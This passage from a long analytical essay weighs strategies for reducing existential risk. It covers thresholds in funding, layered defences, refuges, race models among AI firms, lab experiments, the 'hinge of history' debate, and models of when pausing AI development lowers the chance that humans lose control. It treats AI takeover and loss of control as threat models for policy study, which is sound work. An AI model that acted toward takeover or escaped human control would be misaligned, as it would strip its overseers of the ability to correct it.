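A package of 20 units is worth exactly as much at 80 as at 100, but its first unit is worth almost 2,000 times as much at 100 as at 80. At 80, the package's average value per unit is about 600 times the value of the first unit alone.

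The right figure depends on what the donor controls. A donor who can pay for all 20 units should use 2.5 points a unit. One who can pay for only one unit, and expects nobody else to follow, should use 0.004. But if that unit also raises by one percentage point the chance that others will fund the remaining 19, it adds another half a point, over 100 times its direct effect. A small grant far below the threshold therefore matters much more for the money it attracts than for what it buys.

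Donors with the same beliefs and values can also rank strategies differently because their budgets differ, so no single cost-effectiveness figure can be right for all of them. Suppose an alternative strategy adds one point per unit at any level of spending. If effort on the package starts at 80, a donor with one unit should choose the alternative, which adds 1 point instead of 0.004. A donor with 20 units should fund the package, which adds 50 points instead of 20. The ranking changes at a budget of about 15 units. A very rich donor should fund the package until effort reaches 110 and then switch to the alternative, because the next unit of the package adds less than a point.

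In practice, donors seldom know how much others will contribute. If a donor expects others to reach 80 but with a standard deviation of 10, one extra unit adds about 0.8 points instead of 0.004, because others may well get close to the threshold on their own. If the donor expects them to reach 100, with the same uncertainty, the extra unit adds 3.6 points instead of 7.9. Uncertainty about other people's effort smooths out the step, so dividing a programme's total effect by its cost becomes less misleading. It would be exactly right if the required level were equally likely to lie anywhere in the stretch that the programme covers. (The same rule applies to the ethical level in the basin-of-attraction argument, if there is one.)

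### Layers of defence

A danger usually has to get past several defences before it kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from leading to extinction. For any one hazard, the probability of extinction is

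p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails if prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails if both of the others have.

Suppose the hazard is an engineered virus, and c is 10 percent, g is 20 percent and e is 5 percent. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 percent. Halving any one of the three chances halves it to 0.05 percent, so equal proportional cuts are worth the same in every layer. But a cut of one percentage point removes more of the risk when the chance is smaller. It removes a fifth of the risk if taken off e, a tenth if taken off c and a twentieth if taken off g. A funder should therefore compare the cost of halving each chance.

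Halving the chance of failure is usually hardest when failure is almost certain. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, its effects will probably be global before anyone can respond, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food production.

A small donor is much better placed here than when 20 units short of a threshold, because cutting any layer's chance of failing by 1 percent removes 1 percent of the risk, whether or not anyone else contributes. The donor can put everything into the layer where a proportional cut is cheapest. As the cheap improvements there run out, the next dollar does more good in another layer, so a large enough budget should cover all three. Defence in depth is therefore advice for governments and large foundations more than for someone making a single grant.

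Some projects strengthen every layer at once. Preventing a regional war, for example, might preserve the international cooperation that all three need. If it cut each layer's chance of failure by 10 percent, the overall risk would fall by 27 percent. A funder who looked for the best project within each layer could easily miss it.

The formula can mislead if improving one layer changes the chance of failure in the next. Better hospitals might contain only the milder pandemics, which would never have killed everyone. In the virus example, g could then fall from 20 to 10 percent while e rose from 5 to 10 percent, because only the worst pandemics would still become global. The risk of extinction would not change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation, though they mention that restrictions on movement during a pandemic might slow research into a treatment.

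### Rebuilding after a collapse

The last of the three layers may contain a real threshold. After a disaster that kills most people, humanity recovers only if enough survivors have the food and skills to rebuild. A refuge changes the outcome only if the survivors outside it are too few to rebuild without its occupants, but enough with them.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that too few people survive a global catastrophe outside the refuge for humanity to recover and, if so, a 30 percent chance that the refuge adds enough survivors. The refuge then prevents extinction in 3 percent of global catastrophes. Humanity would have recovered without it in 90 percent, and dies out despite it in the other 7 percent.

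The best size for a refuge depends on how uncertain we are about the minimum number of people it needs. Suppose the minimum could be anywhere from a tenth of the best guess to ten times as much, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain it. Each time the refuge's population doubles within that range, the chance that it is large enough rises by about 15 percentage points. Going from a tenth of the best guess to a fifth therefore adds as much as going from the best guess to twice that number, but needs only a tenth as many extra places. So if nobody knows the minimum to within a factor of ten, a small refuge can be good value even though it will probably be too small.

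It isn't even clear which minimum population matters. Far fewer people may be needed to avoid dying out from inbreeding or a run of bad luck than to keep up farming and medicine, or eventually rebuild industry. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish damage to the environment, such as dust that stops crops from growing for years, from the loss of a capability that society needs. Losing a capability might lead to extinction only hundreds or thousands of years later, when a disaster strikes that a more advanced society could have prevented. They think it is an open question how likely a collapse of civilisation is to be permanent.

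Parfit's first nuclear war would leave 80 million people alive. If they failed to recover, lost harvests, continued fighting or lost technology would be more likely reasons than a shortage of people, and a refuge full of people would not help much with those three problems.

Jebari, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite, suggests isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people in them at all times. Beckstead doubts that they would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some protection. He therefore thinks the example's 10 percent is too high. His doubt is most plausible for a disease that travels with people and least plausible for a darkened sky that ruins harvests everywhere, since a submarine crew must eventually come ashore to eat.

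### Damage that builds up

Harm can build up towards a threshold just as effort can. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, it happens through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event that it might once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

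Her example takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The problems also make each other worse. For instance, when people resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, which weakens democratic institutions further.

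A simple model illustrates how harms that look minor could add up to a large risk. Suppose society suffers one serious shock a year, and the chance that it causes a permanent collapse is 2^−R, where R is society's resilience. If R is 10, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year. Each unit of resilience lost doubles the risk, so after five losses it is 3.1 percent. The first loss adds 0.1 percentage points and the fifth adds 1.6, so judging the fifth loss by the effect of the first would underestimate it by a factor of 16.

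In this model, restoring a little resilience always helps, and it helps most when society is already fragile. Nobody has to know exactly where the breaking point is, because the size of the next shock is uncertain. Someone comparing strategies therefore can't assign zero value to work on fraud or surveillance just because neither could cause a collapse alone.

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the harms accumulating. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can do irreversible damage. Institutions and labour markets, however, can recover between shocks, while the atmosphere mostly doesn't. She allows for partial recoveries but supposes that society becomes more fragile overall. If society instead recovers fully within a few years, the tenth disruption does no more harm than the first. She also leaves it to other research to locate the critical thresholds,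 and suggests using historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. Her argument gives funders a reason to include these social harms in their models, but it doesn't yet provide a number to use for them.

### When a firm's incentives switch

Competitors' choices can also create thresholds. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in "doom". If the industry's resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety.

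In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of achieving it is negative, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 200 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 40 percent. The expected value of achieving AGI is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 for the winner. Four firms are racing, and a fifth is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, it expects to lose 80. If it joins, has a one-in-five chance of winning and leaves the chance of doom unchanged, it expects to lose only 68. So it joins, although all five firms would be better off if none of them raced. It would stay out only if its entry raised the chance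 of doom by more than about 5.5 percentage points.

The critical size also determines whether some policies help or harm. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when it arrives if the market is below the critical size, because firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if the market is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market and increase it in a less crowded one. Suppose the limit would remove two points of risk above the critical size and add one point below it. The limit is then worth having only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the market is above the critical size. A merger that took the market below that size could make a helpful limit harmful.

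It is unclear how much weight such a cutoff deserves, because models of this kind can differ even on the direction of an effect. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), who also worked on the 2026 paper, additional competitors make the players less reckless, and the main danger comes from having at least two. Reducing the number of AI firms from five to three would look useful in the newer model and harmful in the older one.

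Researchers also disagree about whether a greater danger makes firms more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. A firm suffers the same catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys an unsafe system, so the size of the loss cancels out when the firm compares deploying first with waiting. According to Tan, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives the opposite result, with mutual restraint becoming stable once the expected loss from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

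Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that danger can restrain firms that observe each other and can pause or resume at any time. In their model, safety advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the hazard is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, pacing, in which they wait for safety to catch up, is stable but racing is not. At hazard levels in between, either pattern can last, so a small change in what each firm expects of the other could switch both from racing to pacing.

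Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, but by only 4 percent if both kept to the safety level. If the hazard is constant whenever they are ahead of that level, pacing is better for the two firms only when the hazard exceeds 6 percent a year. Because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, they would prefer to race at a hazard just below that, even though the chance of disaster within a decade would be about 45 percent. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, so a modest project that helps rivals check on each other might have a large effect.

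Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh mainly over what a firm's restraint achieves. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will continue whatever the firm does. In Fudenberg and Koh, a pause by one firm can lead the other to pause too.

### Experiments with a threshold

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people cooperate to avoid crossing a threshold. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) argues that countries could agree to avoid a climate catastrophe without outside enforcement if not crossing the threshold was clearly worth the cost, because the catastrophe itself would be the punishment for failing. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Germany played a game with this structure in groups of ten.

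Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Each student also had a separate €20 that they couldn't spend, which ensured that nobody lost money overall. The students first proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges of their own contributions, then chose how much to contribute.

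When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. The average group pledged 158 chips and contributed 77, and only one group contributed enough to reduce the probability of the loss at all, from 100 to 93 percent. With both kinds of uncertainty, three groups reduced it, to between 80 and 91 percent. All four of these groups still suffered the loss, because the thresholds, set afterwards by a computerised spinning wheel, were higher than their contributions.

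The rule for small additions explains the difference. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have contributed 135, a student can prevent a €15 loss by buying 15 chips for €6. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student, who also receives the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the group would do best to contribute 200 chips, but each student gains by not buying expensive ones.

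An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 payment, so contributing is worthwhile only if each chip reduces the expected loss by at least that much. Dividing €15 by €0.95 gives 15.8, so the theory predicts cooperation if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips, and failure if it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five ranges and 100 students for each:

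| Possible threshold, in chips | Value to the buyer of the lower risk from one chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | none | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With 140 to 160, no group avoided it. (The results for exactly 150 and for 100 to 200 match those in the 2012 paper, so they may not be an independent replication.)

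Research into where a threshold lies can therefore be of little use until it has narrowed the range enough. In this game, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 did not help any group reach safety, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a great difference. A funder who valued such research by how much uncertainty it removed would overrate the early progress and underrate the last step. Still, a vague warning may be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that, in other experiments, people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced no threshold.

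The experiments are weaker evidence about governments. There were only ten groups in each version of the game, and the students were identical players who made one decision for small sums. They knew the exact range of possible thresholds and that every value within it was equally likely. Governments don't have that information about the climate, let alone about AI. On the other hand, states negotiate for years and can punish those who refuse to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside the agreement. States also differ greatly in size. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes that avoiding a climate threshold may be impossible without a few large emitters such as China and the United States. If one of them is confident that enough others will act, it has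 a selfish reason to act too.

The size of the loss matters too. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been 100 chips, and the theory would have predicted that they could cooperate even with a range of 100 to 200. Extinction is a far greater loss relative to the cost of most precautions, so the students' failure doesn't show that governments would fail too. But this reasoning holds only if each government believes its own contribution noticeably changes the chance of catastrophe. In Tan's race, a firm that holds back doesn't change that chance, because its rival deploys anyway, so a larger catastrophe gives the firm no extra reason to hold back.

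## When modest actions matter most

Near a threshold, the value of a small contribution depends on how much other people have already done, and it can depend just as strongly on when the contribution is made. Suppose an asteroid is due to hit the Earth in 2060. If a spacecraft changes its speed by one centimetre a second in 2040, the asteroid will be about one Earth radius off course twenty years later, ignoring the details of orbital mechanics. A week before impact, the same shift would take a push about a thousand times as strong. A much earlier push could be weaker still, but until someone had worked out the orbit, nobody would know which way to push.

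The danger in this example comes in 2060, but the best time to act is decades earlier. A model therefore has to identify critical decision points by comparing what the same effort achieves at different dates. Looking for the date when risk is highest can give the wrong answer.

### Is the present unusually influential?

Parfit thought humanity had reached such a point. In *Reasons and Persons* he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they survived this period, their descendants could spread through the galaxy.

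MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that Parfit was wrong to say we are. He ties this to the choice between trying to do good now and investing the money so that someone can do more good later. The time of perils hypothesis would favor acting now, as would the view that some set of values will soon become permanent. MacAskill thinks the evidence for these views is too weak to overcome a very low prior probability (the probability before considering the evidence).

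The prior probability that this century is the most influential is low because there may be so many centuries to come. If humanity lasts 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Raising that to an even chance would require evidence about 10,000 times as likely if this century is the most influential as if it is not.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this argument works only for a version of the hypothesis that differs from the traditional one. Parfit's claim was about how much depends on a period of a few centuries, not whether an extra dollar does more good today than it ever will again. Mogensen also finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous in ways that matter.

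Their dispute is partly about how to handle uncertainty over the length of the future. Suppose humanity will last either ten centuries or a million, with equal probability. The average length is about 500,000 centuries, which would give a prior of 1 in 500,000. Mogensen rightly prefers to average the two priors, 1 in 10 and 1 in a million, which gives about 5 percent.

However, the correction helps less with decisions than it seems to. Nearly all of the 5 percent comes from the case where humanity lasts only ten centuries, and there is much less to gain from being in the most influential century if there are only ten. If the future is long, the prior is still one in a million.

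A stronger reply is that people can see roughly where they are in history. All of humanity still lives on one planet and has had nuclear weapons for less than a century. Only early generations can affect nearly everyone who will ever live, and a civilisation can last a million centuries only if few of them are dangerous. Treating this century as a random draw is therefore odd. These facts make odds of one in a million look far too low, though they don't establish that the next century will be less influential than this one.

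MacAskill also argues that people's ability to influence events has grown over time and will probably keep growing. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would hardly have known where to start, and people in 2400 may think the same about us. But this trend favours waiting only if the important choices are still open then. MacAskill now expects that several events this century could have effects as lasting as extinction, which is the kind of evidence he found too weak in 2020.

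A foundation deciding whether to spend now or invest needs to compare the present only with the time when it would otherwise spend the money, not with all of history. Suppose it can earn 5 percent a year after inflation, so that $1 million becomes $4.3 million in 30 years. Suppose also that each year there is a 2 percent chance that it loses the money or abandons its purpose, and a 0.5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. The expected sum that a surviving humanity can use is then about $2 million. The foundation should spend now if a dollar does more than twice as much good today as it would in 30 years. That could easily be true even if the present is not the most influential time in history.

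Over 200 years, the same assumptions turn $1 million into more than $100 million, so spending now is better only if a dollar does over 100 times as much good today as it would then. Few people should trust an investment plan that long, and the money is useless if the decision it was meant to influence comes first. The Effective Altruism Forum's *hinge of history* entry notes that the debate may also affect which causes people favour. Someone who expects a later hinge has more reason to build up knowledge and institutions.

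### Keeping options open

Waiting can also be valuable for a reason that doesn't depend on earning interest. Suppose a government is deciding whether to release a technology that it could never withdraw. There is an even chance that the technology is safe and releasing it does 100 units of good. Otherwise, releasing it does 60 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 50 − 30 = 20.

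The government could instead spend a year testing, which reduces whatever the release is worth by 5 percent. If the test is perfect, the government releases the technology only when it is safe, and the expected value is 0.5 × 95 = 47.5. Waiting the year is therefore worth an extra 27.5. An imperfect test still makes waiting worthwhile if it is right at least 64 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the government can act on a bad result. If it has only a 10 percent chance of being able to stop the release, waiting is worth about 22, barely more than releasing at once. If it has a 90 percent chance, waiting is worth about 45. Most of the value of waiting therefore comes from work that someone has to do before the test, such as passing a law or hiring inspectors.

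*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a strategy of this kind for AI. Governments would avoid overregulating in the short term while building up the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The paper argues that this can reduce risk without much effect on innovation. But if the danger rises sharply within a few months, a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late to use the powers it has built up.

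Keeping options open can also mean acting quickly. A species on the edge of extinction may die out, or a treaty open for signature until December may close, before better information is available.

### Leverage on short and long AI timelines

People who work on AI risk often argue that they should plan for advanced AI to arrive soon. They argue that their work should achieve more in that case, because few people are ready for it and an AI takeover seems more likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies that this argument leaves out what happens after people avoid a takeover.

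The paper separates the probability of a scenario from leverage, the good an action would do if that scenario happened. For work against AI takeover, leverage is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

Two researchers separately estimated the second factor for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. Each multiplied their probabilities that humanity would avoid an extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes, put people with good enough values in charge, and then avoid mistakes in working out or combining those values. An estimate of 1 would mean that a future close to the best possible is certain.

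| AI research fully automated by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first researcher's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, which makes 2035 stand out slightly less. The future looks worse with early AI because a small group is more likely to seize power during a sudden change. It looks worse with late AI mainly because China is more likely to lead, and both researchers think power is more likely to become extremely concentrated there.

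Removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario is then worth as much as removing 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start today may well be able to reduce risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one. Funders probably can't, because it takes time to train people and start organisations with their money. The community concerned with these risks has also grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would be two to six times as large.

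For work that improves the future once humanity has avoided a takeover, leverage is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. That chance is probably higher if AI comes late, so Forethought tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on longer timelines, such as 2045.

A researcher choosing which scenario to plan for still has to multiply her leverage in each one by its probability. Suppose she could remove two points of risk in the 2027 scenario and one in the 2035 scenario. On the first set of estimates, her leverage is 1.6 times as high in the 2027 scenario. She should still plan for the 2035 scenario if she thinks it is more than 1.6 times as likely as the other.

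The estimates deserve little weight, since Forethought says it could have ranked the 2027 scenario first if it had made them on a different day. The formula is more useful because it shows that high risk alone doesn't imply high leverage.

### The value of one more month

The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the same reasoning to months instead of decades. It models a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that humans permanently lose control of AI.

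Those numbers come from the AI Futures Project, not from Gan. The forecasting group published them in August 2026 in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. The paper describes a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. "For the sake of example", the group supposes that the assessors put the risk at 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under this system. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve at this stage and how hard it will be to control.

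In Gan's model, capability F rises from 0 to 1, and the hazard rate per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of having a model of that capability in use, and k is the transition hazard of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the risk from every later model.

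A lab running at full speed puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research. Each month of this research adds 0.086 to S and so removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this rate. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The model therefore isn't evidence that such a pause would work that well, though it can show what else follows if it would.

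If the lab pauses for a month and then continues as before, it gains knowledge that reduces the hazard still ahead. It also spends another month exposed to the model it already has. The net value of the first moments of a pause, per month, is

learning rate × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, so at the start the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A pause of one month would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Gan's formulas give these values for later starts:

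| Month of the pause | Hazard still ahead | Hazard that learning removes | Hazard of standing still | Net value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value turns negative at month 15.9. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, because capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast. By month 16 the lab is already running a dangerous model, and the remaining hazard is too small for new knowledge to offset the risk of running that model for another month. As with the asteroid, the best time to act is long before the danger peaks.

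This pattern does not depend heavily on the full-speed risk being 75 percent. If it were 25 percent and the learning rate stayed the same, every value in the table would shrink by about four fifths, but the sign would change in the same month. If a 12-month pause lowered the risk only from 75 to 60 percent, the learning rate would be about 0.037. The first month would then be worth 0.048, and the value would turn negative about a month and a half earlier.

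The value of pausing also depends on how the lab uses its computing power during the pause. If it moves the power it had used for capability research to safety, it learns about twice as fast, and the first month is worth 0.255. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

Slowing down can even be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, one rule that gives most computing power to customers and safety work, stretching the 18 months to 30, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points because people spend longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the very start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit would shrink or reverse if moving faster made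 each step more dangerous.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator might want to promise that risk will never exceed a monthly limit and that development won't fall too far behind a rival. Gan asks when it can keep both promises. In his example, the limit is a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

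The final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, about 57 times the limit. S has to reach 4.05 to bring the hazard down to the limit. A lab that used all its computing power for safety research would add at most 0.236 a month, so it would need at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

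This is a generous test, because a lab that devotes everything to safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore also describes a policy under which the lab does build it. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the original 18-month path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of that power instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for safety.

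This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

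If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as Gan assumes, a cheaper version would cost customers only 4.1 percent. Measuring the productivity of safety research might therefore be one of the most valuable modest actions available. A study that raised the lowest plausible figure from 0.5 to 0.7 would make it possible to keep both promises, though an equal increase from 0.2 to 0.4 would not. Such a study would be hard because researchers have no agreed way to observe how much a safety technique lowers the chance of losing control.

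A lab can also stay within the monthly limit and still face a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy does much better because its hazard stays far below the limit for most of that time. If research is only half as productive as he assumes, and the full-speed risk is held at 75 percent, enforcing the limit by slowing the lab just enough to stay under it takes 25 months of delay and raises the total risk by 6.6 points. A limit on cumulative hazard would address the danger more directly.

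### When a later pause teaches more

The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow AI development late, because it expects safety work to achieve more once more capable AI systems can help with it. Bostrom has a similar expectation when he recommends hurrying to a capable system and then pausing. Gan's basic model favours an early pause because it assumes that researchers learn as much in an early month as in a late one, and that they don't have to relearn anything when a new AI model arrives.

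He relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research into safety:

| Safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at first | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
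| As productive as at first | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A later pause is clearly better only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge loses its value. Even then, pausing immediately loses only about three points. Pausing too late can lose far more, so an early pause is safer for someone who doubts that developers will stop at exactly the right moment.

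A monthly limit on risk can narrow the choice further. With the assumptions in the last row and a limit of 0.15 a month, the lab stays within the limit only if its pause begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. The lab learns too little from an earlier pause to protect the final models, and it has already exceeded the limit before a later one begins. This window is a critical decision point in the strict sense, but a regulator could find it only by knowing the hazard and the learning rate far better than anyone does now.

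If the whole period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the regulator has more time to learn. When Gan refits the model to the same 75 and 40 percent risks, the lowest productivity at which both promises might be possible falls from 0.57 to 0.50. His policy now works at a productivity of 0.59 or more, instead of 0.69, but customers lose 43 percent of five years' services because they wait four years for any. If half of early knowledge is lost and research doesn't become more productive, the best time to start a pause moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3. It is therefore much less certain when to pause than whether to pause at all.

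### Rivals

The 12-month limit on delay stands in for a rival that the model leaves out. Gan adds rivals in companion papers, all of which use the AI Futures Project's example. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend this to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

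A month of delay is valuable in this model too, but each lab bears the full consequences of losing the race and counts only part of the danger it creates. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals match only part of its slowdown. Safety rules alone don't remove the incentive to hurry. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety but could still race, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. Gan builds the 18-month race into the model by choosing how strongly labs respond to the prize, so the model can't show that real labs race for this reason.

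A government that fears losing a race could start by taking computing power from customers instead of from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that doing this early lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers lose about two months' worth of services. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, it falls to 14 percent. This action is modest compared with the other policies, and no one has to give up a lead.

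Rival countries make the timing harder. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying theirs. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses that one-year estimate in a model of two countries. When the follower keeps racing, some rules that make the leader safer raise the risk for the world as a whole. A monthly limit on risk, for example, slows the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up by building a very capable but less safe system of its own.

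If both countries agree to pause, each has to detect a secret breakout in time to respond. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that cheats can catch up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning but less than six after two years. Closer monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends that limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

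The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. The exact dates in Gan's example depend on values he assumed for each country, but the mechanism is plausible as long as chips keep accumulating. If so, work on cheaper inspection would be most useful before a pause begins, while both countries still have a year to respond to cheating.

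## Where the probabilities and effect sizes come from

Gan's results start from two example figures from the AI Futures Project, a 75 percent risk at full speed and about 40 percent under regulation. The first is a level of risk, and the difference between the two is an effect size, the change a strategy makes to that level. Every comparison of strategies needs both a risk level and an effect size, but researchers have studied risk levels far more. Forecasters have answered long surveys about how likely a catastrophe is. Effect sizes are often little more than guesses, such as Newberry's placeholder of 1 in 20 or the 1 percent that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for their health programme.

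An error in the probability distorts the result as much as a proportional error in the effect size. A strategy that removes a fiftieth of a 10 percent risk lowers it by 20 basis points. If either the risk or the fraction removed is overestimated tenfold, the true reduction is only 2 basis points. When two strategies address the same hazard, the comparison between them depends only on their effect sizes.

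### Records, fault trees and opinions

No full-scale nuclear war has ever happened, so estimates of its probability can draw on records of false alarms instead. Between 1977 and 1983, American officers met to assess a possible missile attack between 43 and 255 times a year, and took the matter to the next level at most twice in any year. A fault tree combines the frequency of such alarms with the chance that each later safeguard fails. In 2013, Anthony Barrett and others used one to estimate the annual risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia starting by mistake, and their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 7 percent.

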